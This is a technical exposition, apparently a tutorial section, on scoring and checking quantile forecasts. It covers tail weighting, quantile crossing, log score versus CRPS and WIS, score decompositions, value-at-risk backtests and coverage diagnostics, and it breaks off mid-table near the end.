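An average over quantile levels can hide the differences that matter to the user. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, Browell and Fasiolo (2021) forecast electricity demand minus the output of local wind and solar farms in 14 regions of Great Britain. A grid operator who accepts a shortage of reserve power for about four hours a year needs quantiles as extreme as the 0.0005 level. Browell and Fasiolo extended one set of central forecasts into the tails in three ways. The three versions differ only at levels outside the range from 0.025 to 0.975 (0.05 to 0.95 in four regions), so their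 average loss over the nine deciles is identical.

The three methods differed a great deal in use. Ordinary quantile regression was miscalibrated below the 1% level and above the 99% level in every region. The other two methods used a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, and their tails were consistent with calibration. Letting the spread of that distribution vary with the weather and expected demand, rather than keeping it fixed, cut the upward reserve the operator would need by up to 24.6%.

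Browell and Fasiolo warn that scores for the extreme levels alone are too noisy to distinguish between forecasters, because so few outcomes fall in the tails. They compared calibration and interval widths in the tails instead.

A compromise is to keep all the levels but weight them unequally. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) lists τ² as a weight that emphasises the right tail. *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression perspective* (2025) uses the same weight, and (1 − τ)² for the left tail, because underestimating inflation can be worse than overestimating it. With the weight τ², the expected contribution of the 0.99 level rises from a fifteenth of the median's to about a quarter. The weights change how much an error at one level counts relative to errors at other levels, but not what a forecaster should report at any level.

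An organiser can also weight outcomes instead of levels. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts a weight w(x) inside the integral of squared differences:

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² w(x) dx.

If the hospital has 120 ordinary beds, it might set w to 1 above 120 and 0 below, so that only the beds in the overflow ward count. The scoringrules documentation explains that this is the same as raising every forecast value and outcome below 120 to 120 and then computing the ordinary CRPS.

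The forecaster's 0.9 quantile might be 130 in January and 70 in July, so weighting high levels emphasises the top of the forecast in both months, even though 70 patients wouldn't cause overcrowding. Weighting outcomes above 120 instead emphasises the weeks when overcrowding is possible. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) judges threshold weighting generally more useful for this reason. For contests like the Hub, quantile weighting has the practical advantage of needing only the reported quantiles.

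Neither method adds information about very rare events. Suppose the hospital counts only admissions above 200 and never sees that many during the evaluation. Each week's threshold-weighted score is the integral of (1 − F(x))² above 200, so the forecaster who gave the least probability to such a surge gets the best score, whether or not that low probability was justified. The score is still proper, because over a long enough period the rare surge would penalise that forecaster heavily. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) found in simulations that statistical tests based on weighted scores did not consistently detect the better forecaster more often than tests based on unweighted scores. The weighted tests' advantage vanished at extreme thresholds when the better forecast had the heavier tail.

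### Quantiles that cross

A model that estimates each level separately can produce quantiles in the wrong order, such as a median of 120 and a 0.9 quantile of 110. No distribution can have these quantiles, since the probability of 110 or fewer patients can't exceed the probability of 120 or fewer. This crossing also invalidates the decomposition of the WIS, because an interval whose upper end is below its lower end has a negative width.

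Sorting the values fixes this, making the median 110 and the 0.9 quantile 120. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) calls this method "rearrangement" and develops its statistical theory. Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting lowers the total pinball loss whenever the values are out of order, whatever the outcome.

Their proof compares the losses before and after swapping two crossed values. Suppose the level τ₁ is below τ₂ but its forecast is higher by an amount d. There are three cases, depending on whether the outcome falls above both forecasts, between them or below both, and in each the swap saves (τ₂ − τ₁) × d. In the example, that is 0.4 × 10 = 4:

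| Admissions | Total loss for 120 and 110 | Total loss after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 37 | 33 |
| 115 | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 11 | 7 |

A series of such swaps can sort a longer list, so the result extends to any number of levels. Fakoor and colleagues prove the same result for isotonic projection, which replaces crossed values with their average (here, 115 for both levels).

Sorting guarantees a better score, but the forecast may still be poor, for example because both values are far too low. Frequent crossing suggests that the model has too little data to estimate its levels separately. An organiser should decide in advance whether to sort crossed submissions or return them, because sorting only some teams' forecasts would distort the comparison.

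### Comparison with the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the main alternative for whole distributions. Unlike the CRPS and WIS, it gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome. With the sign of the log score reversed so that lower is better, Bracher and colleagues show how the two approaches can disagree about a pair of count forecasts:

| | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
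| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| 0.95 quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Log score if the outcome is 190 | 9.37 | 9.69 |
| WIS if the outcome is 190 | 103.9 | 87.8 |

F has the better log score because its heavier tail gave 190 a probability of about 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 16,000 for G. But G has the better WIS because its quantiles were generally closer to 190.

If these were forecasts of hospital beds, G would have been more useful, because a manager who planned for the 0.95 quantile would have had 128 beds ready instead of 118. This is the argument for a score that depends on distance, and Bracher and colleagues find it persuasive for epidemics like COVID-19, where outcomes far from the forecast are common.

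The case for the log score is strongest when the forecast is a scientific claim about how probable each outcome was. Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. On that view, F described the world slightly better, and it doesn't matter that G put more probability on 130, because the outcome was 190. The log score also suits users for whom a single badly misguided forecast does great harm. Once the outcome passes the outermost quantile, each further patient adds 1 to the WIS of both F and G, so G's lead stays at 16.1, while F's lead on the log score keeps growing.

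The log score's severity has a drawback. For the air pressure forecasts from the Pacific Northwest, Gneiting and Raftery also looked for the multiple of the weather runs' spread that gave the best score for the whole distribution, which was 1.62 under the CRPS but 2.41 under the log score. The log score penalised the few accidentally narrow forecasts so heavily that widening all of them improved the overall score. The log score of a density can also be exploited when outcomes take only certain values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 machine-learning contest, where putting tall, narrow spikes on the possible values improved scores.

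The scores also differ in which imperfect forecasts they rank higher. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and two forecasters know the mean but misjudge the spread, one by doubling it and the other by halving it:

| Forecast standard deviation | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.42 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.656 |
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.610 |

Both scores rank the correct forecast first, as proper scores must, but the log score ranks the overcautious forecaster second, while the CRPS ranks the overconfident one second. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS favors the overconfident forecaster over the overcautious one for every family of distributions that differ only in scale. Which of the two the log score favors depends on the family, but it is usually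 the overcautious one, as it is here.

This matters because an organiser normally has to choose among forecasters who are all wrong to some degree. Buchweitz and colleagues found that, among leading teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, those with relatively narrow forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the CRPS as under the log score. SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete, for example, ranked sixth on the log score and second on the CRPS. An organiser who selects by CRPS or WIS should therefore expect some bias towards overconfident models.

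The tail levels favour wider forecasts. At the 0.99 level, the expected pinball loss in the normal example is 0.047 for the forecaster who doubled the spread and 0.072 for the one who halved it. The average is biased towards narrow forecasts because the middle levels dominate it, so giving the tails more weight reduces the bias.

In the comparison of 26 FluSight models, two models from the FluOutlook team had good WIS and CRPS but exceptionally poor log scores, because their forecasts were well centred but had tails that were too light. The best three models were the same under every score. The WIS also agreed well with the old, improper multibin log score, so a distance-sensitive score can apparently provide the leniency that FluSight's organisers wanted while remaining proper. Where full distributions are available, computing both the WIS and the log score takes little computation, and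 a large disagreement between them is a reason to check the tails.

### One time step at a time

Averaging over levels scores each week's distribution separately. If the hospital receives forecasts for the next two weeks, the usual practice is to compute the WIS for each week and average the two scores. This average doesn't measure whether the forecaster understood how the weeks are related.

Suppose two forecasters each predict weekly admissions with a normal distribution of mean 100 and standard deviation 20. One believes that the weeks are independent, and the other that the second week will have exactly as many admissions as the first. Their weekly quantiles are identical, so their scores are too. But the 0.9 quantile of total admissions over the two weeks is 236 for the first forecaster and 251 for the second, which matters to a manager ordering supplies for both weeks.

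The omission is common in current forecasting software. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) notes that pretrained models that output separate quantiles for each time step leave the dependence between steps unspecified. Models that simulate whole future paths specify this dependence, but an average quantile score computed step by step doesn't measure whether they get it right.

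Scoring a total, such as admissions over the fortnight, tests one consequence of the dependence. Bracher and colleagues note that cumulative and weekly counts give the same WIS one week ahead, because the cumulative count adds the same known number to the forecast and the outcome. Further ahead, the scores differ because a cumulative forecast combines the errors of several weeks.

The energy score evaluates simulated paths directly, using the formula E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′| with whole paths in place of single numbers and straight-line distance in place of the absolute difference. It responds to errors in individual weeks and in how weeks move together. The variogram score focuses on the dependence between weeks by comparing the expected differences between pairs of weeks with the observed differences. Neither score can be computed from separate weekly quantiles, so an organiser who wants to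 evaluate paths has to ask forecasters to submit them.

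## How much a coverage error costs, and what else the loss measures

A forecast close to the true quantile has an expected loss close to the minimum, so a small coverage error costs very little. The exact cost follows from the slope of the expected loss, which is F(t) − τ at a forecast of t. Adding up this slope from the true quantile q_τ to the quoted value q gives the excess expected loss:

E L(q, Y) − E L(q_τ, Y) = ∫_{q_τ}^{q} (F(t) − τ) dt.

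The excess is positive whether q is too high or too low, because the slope changes sign at the true quantile.

Suppose the hospital's true quantile at level 0.9 is 130, the probability of 120 or fewer admissions is 80%, and the 10% probability between 120 and 130 is spread evenly. The gap between F(t) and 0.9 then shrinks steadily from 0.1 at 120 to zero at 130. The excess loss for a forecast of 120 is the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 0.1, or 0.5.

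The same triangle gives a general rule. If the density near the quantile is roughly f, a coverage error of e = F(q) − τ means that the forecast is off by about e/f. The triangle then has height e and base e/f, so

excess loss ≈ e² / (2f).

In the example, f is 0.01 per admission, so 0.1²/0.02 is again 0.5. Because the error is squared, halving a coverage error cuts the loss it adds to about a quarter.

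### A 90% interval with the wrong coverage

An interval score is 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, so the rule applies to intervals too. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and a forecaster issues the interval from −c to c, labelled 90%. Its expected interval score is

2c + 40 × [φ(c) − c(1 − Φ(c))],

where the bracket is the average distance by which outcomes exceed the upper end, counting all others as zero. The factor of 40 is the penalty of 20 per unit, applied at both ends.

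| True coverage | c | Expected interval score | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 7.32 | 77% worse |
| 70% | 1.04 | 5.18 | 26% worse |
| 80% | 1.28 | 4.46 | 8% worse |
| 85% | 1.44 | 4.22 | 2% worse |
| 90% | 1.64 | 4.13 | best |
| 95% | 1.96 | 4.30 | 4% worse |
| 99% | 2.58 | 5.21 | 26% worse |

Intervals that miss twice as often as they should raise the expected loss by only 8%. The approximate rule is accurate for small errors. At 88% coverage it gives an excess of 0.019, compared with an exact value of 0.018. At 80% it gives 0.48 instead of 0.33, because the normal density rises towards the centre, so the interval is too narrow by less than the rule implies.

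An 8% difference is also hard to detect. With correct intervals and 50 independent weeks, the average score has a standard error of about 0.49, which is larger than the 0.33 difference in score between 80% and 90% coverage. Empirical coverage over the same 50 weeks has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a ten-point shortfall is easier to detect from coverage than from the score.

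Better information can also make up for a shortfall in coverage, so a good average loss does not guarantee that intervals cover as often as they should. Suppose one forecaster uses every available predictor and has errors with standard deviation 1, but issues 90% intervals that cover only 80% of outcomes. Another ignores a minor predictor and has errors with standard deviation 1.08, but issues 90% intervals that cover exactly 90%. Expected scores grow in proportion to the standard deviation, and here both forecasters score 4.46. The first one's intervals are 2.56 wide and the second one's are 3.55 wide. A hospital that needs 90% coverage can use the second forecaster's intervals as they are, but should widen the first one's.

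### What a small excess does guarantee

The *excess* loss, unlike the total, limits the coverage error. If the density never exceeds K, the triangle for a coverage error of e has an area of at least e²/(2K), so the error is at most √(2K × excess). Chen and Li (2025), in *Colorful Pinball*, credit this bound to Plassier and colleagues. But in practice an analyst observes only the total loss. Calculating the excess would require the lowest achievable expected loss, which nobody knows outside a simulation.

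A small excess loss is less informative about the distance from the true quantile, because a forecast can be far off with almost no excess where outcomes are rare. With a density of 0.001 per admission, a forecast that is 20 admissions too low has a coverage error of two percentage points and an excess loss of 0.2. With a density of 0.01, the same distance gives an error of 20 points and an excess of 2. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) therefore assumes a minimum density to convert a bound on excess loss into a bound on the quantile error. Researchers call such results self-calibration inequalities, and *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011), by Steinwart and Christmann, established them for this loss. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) starts from the integral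 above and uses both a minimum and a maximum density.

The density also matters when an analyst averages losses over very different cases. If one hospital's admissions are ten times as spread out as another's, their density is a tenth as high, so the same coverage error adds ten times as much to the loss. With standard deviations of 1 and 10, covering only 50% of outcomes at the small hospital adds 3.2 to its interval score, and covering 80% at the large hospital adds 3.3. In the average, the two failures look almost equally serious.

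Chen and Li respond by multiplying each case's loss by the density at the quantile. The weighted excess loss is then roughly half the squared coverage error, whatever the spread. The density is unknown, so their neural network estimates it from the gap between two nearby quantiles, which is small where outcomes are dense. They report that the weighting improved coverage for individual cases on a range of real datasets. It suits a user who wants equally reliable coverage everywhere. The plain loss is better for a user who pays for every surplus or missing bed, because errors at the large hospital cost more.

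### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The two forecasters who both scored 4.46 had different faults, and an analyst can separate such faults by splitting the average loss into three parts:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration (MCB) is the loss a forecaster could have avoided by correcting the forecasts without new information. Discrimination (DSC) is the gain from distinguishing cases with high outcomes from cases with low ones. Uncertainty (UNC) is the loss of the best constant forecast and is the same for every forecaster.

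Meteorologists have long used such decompositions. To compute one for quantiles, the analyst needs three average losses on the same outcomes: that of the original forecasts, that of recalibrated forecasts and that of a constant. Suppose a forecaster quotes the quantile at level 0.75 for ten weeks, always 100 in quiet weeks and 140 in busy ones:

| Weeks | Forecast | Admissions | Recalibrated forecast |
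|---|---|---|---|
| Five quiet weeks | 100 | 82, 90, 96, 110, 118 | 110 |
| Five busy weeks | 140 | 112, 124, 136, 150, 160 | 150 |

The recalibrated forecast is the value that would have minimised the pinball loss in the weeks with that original forecast. The best constant for all ten weeks is 136. The average losses are 6.35 for the original forecasts, 4.85 after recalibration and 8.35 for the constant, so

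- MCB = 6.35 − 4.85 = 1.50,
- DSC = 8.35 − 4.85 = 3.50,
- UNC = 8.35.

These give 1.50 − 3.50 + 8.35 = 6.35, the original loss. The miscalibration of 1.50 can also be computed as the excess loss from the start of this section, using observed shares instead of probabilities. In each group, 60% of outcomes lie at or below the forecast, which is 15 percentage points too few. The share stays at 60% until the recalibrated value, ten admissions higher, so the excess is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5.

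A forecaster who said 136 every week would have had no miscalibration and no discrimination, and a loss of 8.35. The original forecaster covered only 60% of outcomes instead of 75% but did much better, because knowing which weeks would be busy was worth more than the miscalibration cost. (Ten weeks can't establish that the forecaster is miscalibrated at all. With a true coverage of 75%, six or fewer hits in ten independent weeks happen about 22% of the time.)

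Most forecasters rarely repeat a value, so the analyst has to estimate the recalibrated forecasts from cases with similar forecasts. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) uses isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function of the forecast that minimises the loss. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and calculates the quantile of the outcomes for each forecast value. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower quantile, it merges the two groups and calculates a single quantile for both, repeating this until no reversals remain.

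Dimitriadis and Puke's *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* instead fits a straight line by quantile regression, so the recalibrated forecast is a + b × forecast. In the hospital example, both methods add 10 to every forecast. With more varied forecasts, isotonic regression can follow a curve that a line would miss, but it can also fit noise, which makes both miscalibration and discrimination look larger than they are. Dimitriadis and Puke chose the line partly to avoid this and partly because it let them develop significance tests for the components. A linear miscalibration of zero means only that no straight-line correction would have helped.

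Neither method can produce a negative component, as long as the analyst fits the recalibration with the same loss as the decomposition. Each method can leave the forecasts unchanged or replace them all with a constant, so the fitted correction can't have a higher loss than either of these options. Other methods, such as kernel regression, don't guarantee this.

Gneiting and Resin also combine the components into one number, R* = (DSC − MCB)/UNC. For the hospital, R* is 2/8.35, or 24%, which means the loss is 24% lower than that of the best constant forecast. For models evaluated on the data used to fit them, R* generalises the R² of least-squares regression. On new data, it is negative when miscalibration exceeds discrimination.

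A forecast can have the right overall coverage and still be miscalibrated in this sense. If quiet and busy weeks are equally common, a forecaster who covers every outcome in quiet weeks and half of them in busy weeks has the right coverage of 75%, but recalibration would still lower the loss. *Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles* (2023) calls correct overall coverage unconditional calibration and the stricter property conditional calibration, which reliability diagrams display. Conditional calibration takes account only of the forecast itself, so the constant forecast of 136 meets this standard even though it is predictably too high in quiet weeks and too low in busy ones.

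### The best risk forecast fails the test

Banks use a low quantile of their returns, called the value at risk, to judge how much they could lose on a very bad day. Dimitriadis and Puke compared forecasts of the quantile at level 0.01 for daily returns on S&P 500 futures, over 3,617 trading days from 2008 to the start of 2022. Three of their methods show how far accuracy and calibration can diverge:

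- HAR predicts volatility from price movements within recent trading days, averaged over a day, a week and a month.
- GARCH predicts volatility from daily returns alone.
- Historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of the previous 250 daily returns.

The HAR and GARCH quantiles come from volatility forecasts combined with an assumed normal distribution. The calibration test fits the recalibration line and checks whether its intercept is zero and its slope is one.

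| | HAR | GARCH | Historical simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 4.018 | 4.089 | 5.114 |
| Miscalibration | 0.270 | 0.148 | 0.077 |
| Discrimination | 1.831 | 1.638 | 0.543 |
| Uncertainty | 5.579 | 5.579 | 5.579 |
| p-value of calibration test | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.321 |
| Days with returns below the forecast | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

HAR has the lowest loss but clearly fails the test, while historical simulation passes with the highest loss. Compared with HAR, historical simulation's better calibration lowers its loss by 0.193, but its weaker discrimination raises it by 1.288. It is better calibrated partly because its forecasts are uninformative. Dimitriadis and Puke point out that calibration is relatively easy to achieve with forecasts that hardly vary. HAR and GARCH do not differ significantly in loss, but both beat historical simulation at the 1% level.

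The international Basel rules for banks rely on backtests, which count the days when losses exceeded the forecast. Such tests could lead a supervisor to reject HAR and accept historical simulation, which reacts slowly when a crisis begins. Dimitriadis and Puke consider this a potentially serious shortcoming and recommend judging discrimination as well as calibration.

A bank shouldn't choose its model by backtest alone, but the supervisor would be right to reject the HAR forecasts as they stand. Returns fell below them on about 83 days instead of the expected 36, so a bank that used them to set its capital would have held too little. It makes more sense to correct HAR than to replace it. A straight-line correction, chosen in hindsight, would have lowered its loss to 3.748. The best such correction to historical simulation would have left its loss at about 5.04, because recalibration can't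 add information that the forecasts lack.

Historical simulation's pass is also fragile. It failed two further tests of whether recent breaches help to predict the next one, which matters because several bad days in a row can quickly exhaust a bank's capital. At the 5% level, where more breaches give the tests more data, it breached on 5.2% of days but still failed the calibration test (p = 0.013) that HAR passed (p = 0.518). The comparison at the 1% level may also be somewhat unfair to HAR and GARCH, because the researchers estimated both once, on data up to 2007, while historical simulation used a fresh window of returns every day.

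Loss and coverage can rank models differently on other financial data too. *A Markov duration model with power-law decay via level—slope matching* (Lee, 2026) forecast the time until the next price change in S&P 500 futures and Nvidia shares. The models that did best on quantile loss differed from those that did best on the frequency of extreme outcomes.

In other cases the components show a difference that the total hides. Dimitriadis and Puke used squared error to compare surveys of professional forecasters and consumers on expected US inflation over 154 quarters. The difference in average score was not significant (p = 0.284), and the two surveys were about equally well calibrated. But the professionals discriminated significantly better between periods of high and low inflation (p = 0.037).

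### Does training on the loss produce miscalibrated models?

Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, argue that the pinball loss strikes an arbitrary balance between calibration and sharpness, and that flexible models trained on it can become sharp but badly calibrated. They prove that for any quantile model with perfect coverage on a finite dataset, there is another model with a lower pinball loss and worse coverage.

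Changing a single forecast can lower a model's loss while making its coverage worse. Suppose a model forecasts 130 at level 0.9 for each of ten weeks, and nine outcomes fall at or below 130 while the tenth is 140. Coverage is exactly 90%, and the tenth week's loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Raising only that week's forecast to 185 reduces its loss to 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 but moves coverage to 100%, which is further from the 90% target.

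The construction works only if the new forecast is chosen after the outcome is known. Taken to its limit, it gives a model that memorises every outcome and has zero loss at every level. Squared error has the same weakness, since moving one forecast towards its known outcome lowers the error and can bias the average. The theorem therefore concerns the average loss over a fixed dataset. It doesn't contradict the result that the true quantile, which is calibrated, has the lowest *expected* loss on new cases.

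Chung and colleagues present a more serious challenge, because they measured calibration on new data. In a simulated example, the test loss kept falling during training while calibration worsened and the forecasts became too narrow for the true noise. This is consistent with the decomposition, because the loss falls whenever discrimination grows by more than miscalibration. Stopping training at the lowest test loss can therefore produce a miscalibrated model.

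The researchers also compared training methods on eight standard datasets and ten measurements from a nuclear fusion experiment. The network trained on the pinball loss gave the sharpest forecasts in 15 of the 18 tasks but the best-calibrated ones in only one. They measured calibration error as the average gap, over many levels, between the stated level and the share of outcomes at or below the forecast. On a dataset on building energy needs, the network's calibration error was 9.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for a method that estimates quantiles from the errors of a point forecast in similar cases.

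Several of their results nevertheless point to the fitting, and not to the loss, as the cause:

- The method based on similar cases also had the best pinball loss on the test data of the eight standard datasets. Used as a score, the loss ranked the better-calibrated method first. The network trained to minimise the loss simply hadn't found the forecasts with the lowest loss on new cases.
- One of their proposed replacements is training on the interval score, averaged over all coverage levels. That is still the pinball loss, with more weight on the tails. This network had a lower calibration error than the original one in 15 of the 18 tasks.
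- Training on batches of similar cases instead of random ones improved the calibration of the pinball-trained network on seven of the eight standard datasets, with no change to the loss.

Another of their proposals penalises coverage errors directly and adds a separate penalty for width. The user must then choose the weight on width, which a proper score fixes in advance.

Later work explained why fitting causes undercoverage even under ideal conditions. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied linear quantile regression on data that really do follow a linear model. With d predictors and n observations, a fit at a level τ above 0.5 covers about

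τ − (τ − ½) × d/n

of new outcomes when d and n are large and d/n is small. At level 0.9 with ten observations per predictor, coverage is about 86%.

The shortfall comes from errors in the estimated slopes, which make the forecast too high in some cases and too low in others. In the upper tail, a forecast that is too low loses more coverage than one that is too high by the same amount gains. Suppose the outcome is normal and the forecast at level 0.9 is half a standard deviation too high in half the cases and too low by the same amount in the rest. Coverage is 96% in the first group and 78% in the second, or 87% on average. An error in the intercept can push coverage either way, but Bai and colleagues show that the effect of the slope errors outweighs it in their setting.

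They also prove that undercoverage becomes extreme when a linear model has many more predictors than observations. With symmetric noise, training then produces a model that passes through every observed outcome and covers about 50% of new outcomes, whichever level the analyst asked for. On real data, they find severe undercoverage with neural networks and milder undercoverage with linear models.

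Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) simulated the same effect in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, using 300 observations at level 0.9. About 10% of new outcomes exceeded the forecast with one predictor, which is the correct rate for that level, but more than 20% did with 90 predictors. The second result agrees with the 22% that Bai and colleagues' formula gives.

Gibbs and colleagues correct the bias while still training on the pinball loss. In one of their methods, they train at a higher level than the target. They choose that level by leaving out each observation in turn and checking whether the forecast covers it. In their simulations, this alone restored coverage when there were at least ten observations per predictor. With fewer, even a level close to 1 left too many outcomes above the forecast, so they also added a penalty on large coefficients.

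## Checking coverage and correcting it

A forecast can have a good average loss even when its intervals cover far too few outcomes, so anyone who reports the loss should also report the coverage of each quantile, with a margin of error. With enough cases, they should also split coverage by forecast horizon (how many steps ahead the forecast is) and by whether the forecast was high or low.

### Coverage at every level

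An interval can have the right coverage even when its quantiles are wrong, because errors at its two ends can cancel. Suppose the hospital's forecasts run low, so that only 3% of outcomes are at or below the 0.1 quantile and 83% are at or below the 0.9 quantile. The 80% interval then covers 83 − 3 = 80% of outcomes, as it should. But a manager who plans for the 0.9 quantile will run short of beds in 17% of weeks instead of 10%. For this reason, *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a forecasting model, gives coverage for single quantiles as well as intervals.

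Coverage can also mislead when many outcomes share one value. A perfect forecast of solar power at night has every quantile at zero, so all outcomes are at or below the 0.1 quantile, and that quantile's coverage looks 90 percentage points too high. For such data, an analyst should also compute the share of outcomes strictly below the quantile. The forecast is consistent with calibration if the quantile's level lies between this share and the share at or below the quantile.

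### How much of a gap is chance

If a quantile or interval has true coverage c, the empirical coverage over n independent cases has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). For 90% coverage and 100 weeks, that is 3 percentage points, so an empirical coverage from about 84% to 96% is consistent with the true value. Checking extreme quantiles takes far more data. A perfect forecaster's 0.99 quantile should be exceeded once in 100 weeks on average, but there is a 37% chance that it won't be exceeded at all.

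Banks use a formal version of this check, which Kupiec proposed in 1995. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets it out, the test compares how probable the observed number of misses is under the promised miss rate p and under the observed rate x/n, where x is the number of misses in n cases:

LR = −2 ln[ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ / ((1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ) ].

If coverage is correct and misses are independent, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose the hospital checks its 0.9 quantile over 100 weeks and fails the forecaster if LR exceeds 3.84. The forecaster passes only if admissions exceed the quantile in 5 to 16 of those weeks. LR is 3.45 with 16 misses and 4.60 with 17.

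A pass is therefore weak evidence. A quantile that really covers only 85% of outcomes fails this test about one time in three.

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. Ten misses in 100 weeks give a perfect result even if they all come during one outbreak, when the hospital most needs the forecast. Christoffersen's 1998 test looks for such clusters by counting what happens in the week after a miss. *Bayesian Analysis of Value-at-Risk with Product Partition Models* (2008) gives the counts it needs, which for the hospital might be:

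| | Next week covered | Next week missed |
|---|---|---|
| After a covered week | 83 | 6 |
| After a missed week | 6 | 4 |

A miss follows 6.7% of covered weeks but 40% of missed ones. The test compares the likelihood of the data under these two rates with the likelihood under a single rate of 10/99. The statistic is 7.4, and a value at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time if misses were independent. Analysts can add the coverage and independence statistics to test both properties jointly, as *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) explains. The hospital's forecaster has exactly the right coverage, but it fails the joint test because its total of 0 + 7.4 exceeds the threshold of 5.99.

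Clustered misses also increase the margin of error in measured coverage, because neighbouring weeks partly repeat the same information. With the miss rates in the table, the standard error of coverage over 100 weeks rises from 3 percentage points to about 4.2. Kupiec's test assumes that misses are independent, so it would reject forecasts with correct coverage too often.

Misses can cluster even when the forecasts are perfect. If the hospital receives forecasts four weeks ahead, one unexpected outbreak can make several of them miss before the forecaster can react. Christoffersen's test therefore suits forecasts one step ahead. For longer horizons, analysts can estimate the margin of error by resampling blocks of consecutive weeks, which keeps the dependence within each block. If they have many unrelated series, they can resample whole series.

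Testing 23 levels at four horizons separately takes 92 tests, and a perfect forecaster would fail four or five of them on average at the 5% threshold. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2024) replaces these with a single joint test. It fits the recalibration line described in the previous section for each level and horizon, then tests all the lines together, using a block bootstrap to find the critical value.

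### What faults look like

Two graphs show the kind of error as well as its size. The first is a histogram of probability integral transform (PIT) values. The PIT value, F(y), is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the observed outcome y. If the forecast's 0.9 quantile is 130 patients and 130 arrive, the PIT value is 0.9. When forecasts of a continuous outcome are correct, a tenth of PIT values fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so the histogram is flat.

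An analyst who has only a few quantiles can count the outcomes in each interval they define and divide each count by the interval's probability. The hospital's three quantiles define four intervals, which should contain 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of outcomes.

A reliability diagram plots each level against the share of outcomes at or below that quantile. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The table shows what three common faults might look like:

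| Forecasts | At or below 0.1 quantile | At or below median | At or below 0.9 quantile | Inside 80% interval | PIT histogram | Reliability diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80% | Flat | On the diagonal |
| Too narrow | 20% | 50% | 80% | 60% | U-shaped | Above it at low levels, below it at high levels |
| Too wide | 3% | 50% | 97% | 94% | Humped | Below it at low levels, above it at high levels |
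| Too low | 3% | 33% | 83% | 80% | Rising to the right | Below it throughout |

"Reliability diagram" also refers to a graph for one quantile level, with the forecast value on the horizontal axis and the recalibrated forecast on the vertical axis. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression to compute the recalibrated forecasts. In the ten-week example from the previous section, the recalibrated values were 110 for forecasts of 100 and 150 for forecasts of 140, so both points lie above the diagonal. Forecasts that are too low therefore appear above the diagonal on this graph and below it on the graph of levels. If the points follow a line flatter than the diagonal, the forecasts vary too much, so high forecasts are too high and low ones are too low.

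A flat histogram doesn't guarantee reliable forecasts, because opposite errors can cancel out. Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested several models on British electricity prices for every hour of 2025. A standard benchmark's 90% intervals covered 89.3% of all prices but only 6% of the 52 prices above £200 per megawatt-hour. A neural network's intervals covered 89.5% of all prices and 12% of those high prices. A quantile regression forest, which builds its quantiles from past prices, covered 91.7% of all prices and 71% of the high ones.

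These figures for high prices can mislead because the hours were selected by their outcome. Even a perfect forecaster would cover fewer than 90% of the hours that turned out to be extreme, and a forecaster could improve the figure by raising the upper end of every interval. The comparison between the forest and the network is still informative, because the forest also had the lower pinball loss at level 0.95 over all hours (£1.22 against £1.39). Grouping cases by something known in advance, such as the forecast itself, is a safer way to judge calibration.

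### Pooled, by horizon and conditional

Suppose the hospital's 0.9 quantile covers 96% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead. Pooled over both horizons, coverage is 90% and the coverage error is zero. If the analyst instead calculates the absolute error at each horizon and then averages, the result is six percentage points. A manager who uses only the four-week forecast gets 84% coverage instead of the intended 90%.

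Coverage errors can also cancel within one horizon, between high and low forecasts. A simple check is to sort the forecasts at one level by value, divide them into five equal groups and calculate the coverage of each. Isotonic regression, described in the previous section, can choose the groups automatically.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applied all three measures to 14 models that their developers had trained on large collections of series, so that they could forecast new ones without further training. The researchers tested them on 55 dataset configurations covering fields such as energy, traffic and health. For each model, they averaged the gap between stated level and actual coverage over the levels 0.1 to 0.9. The averages over the 14 models are:

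| Measure | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Pooled over all cases | 6.9 percentage points |
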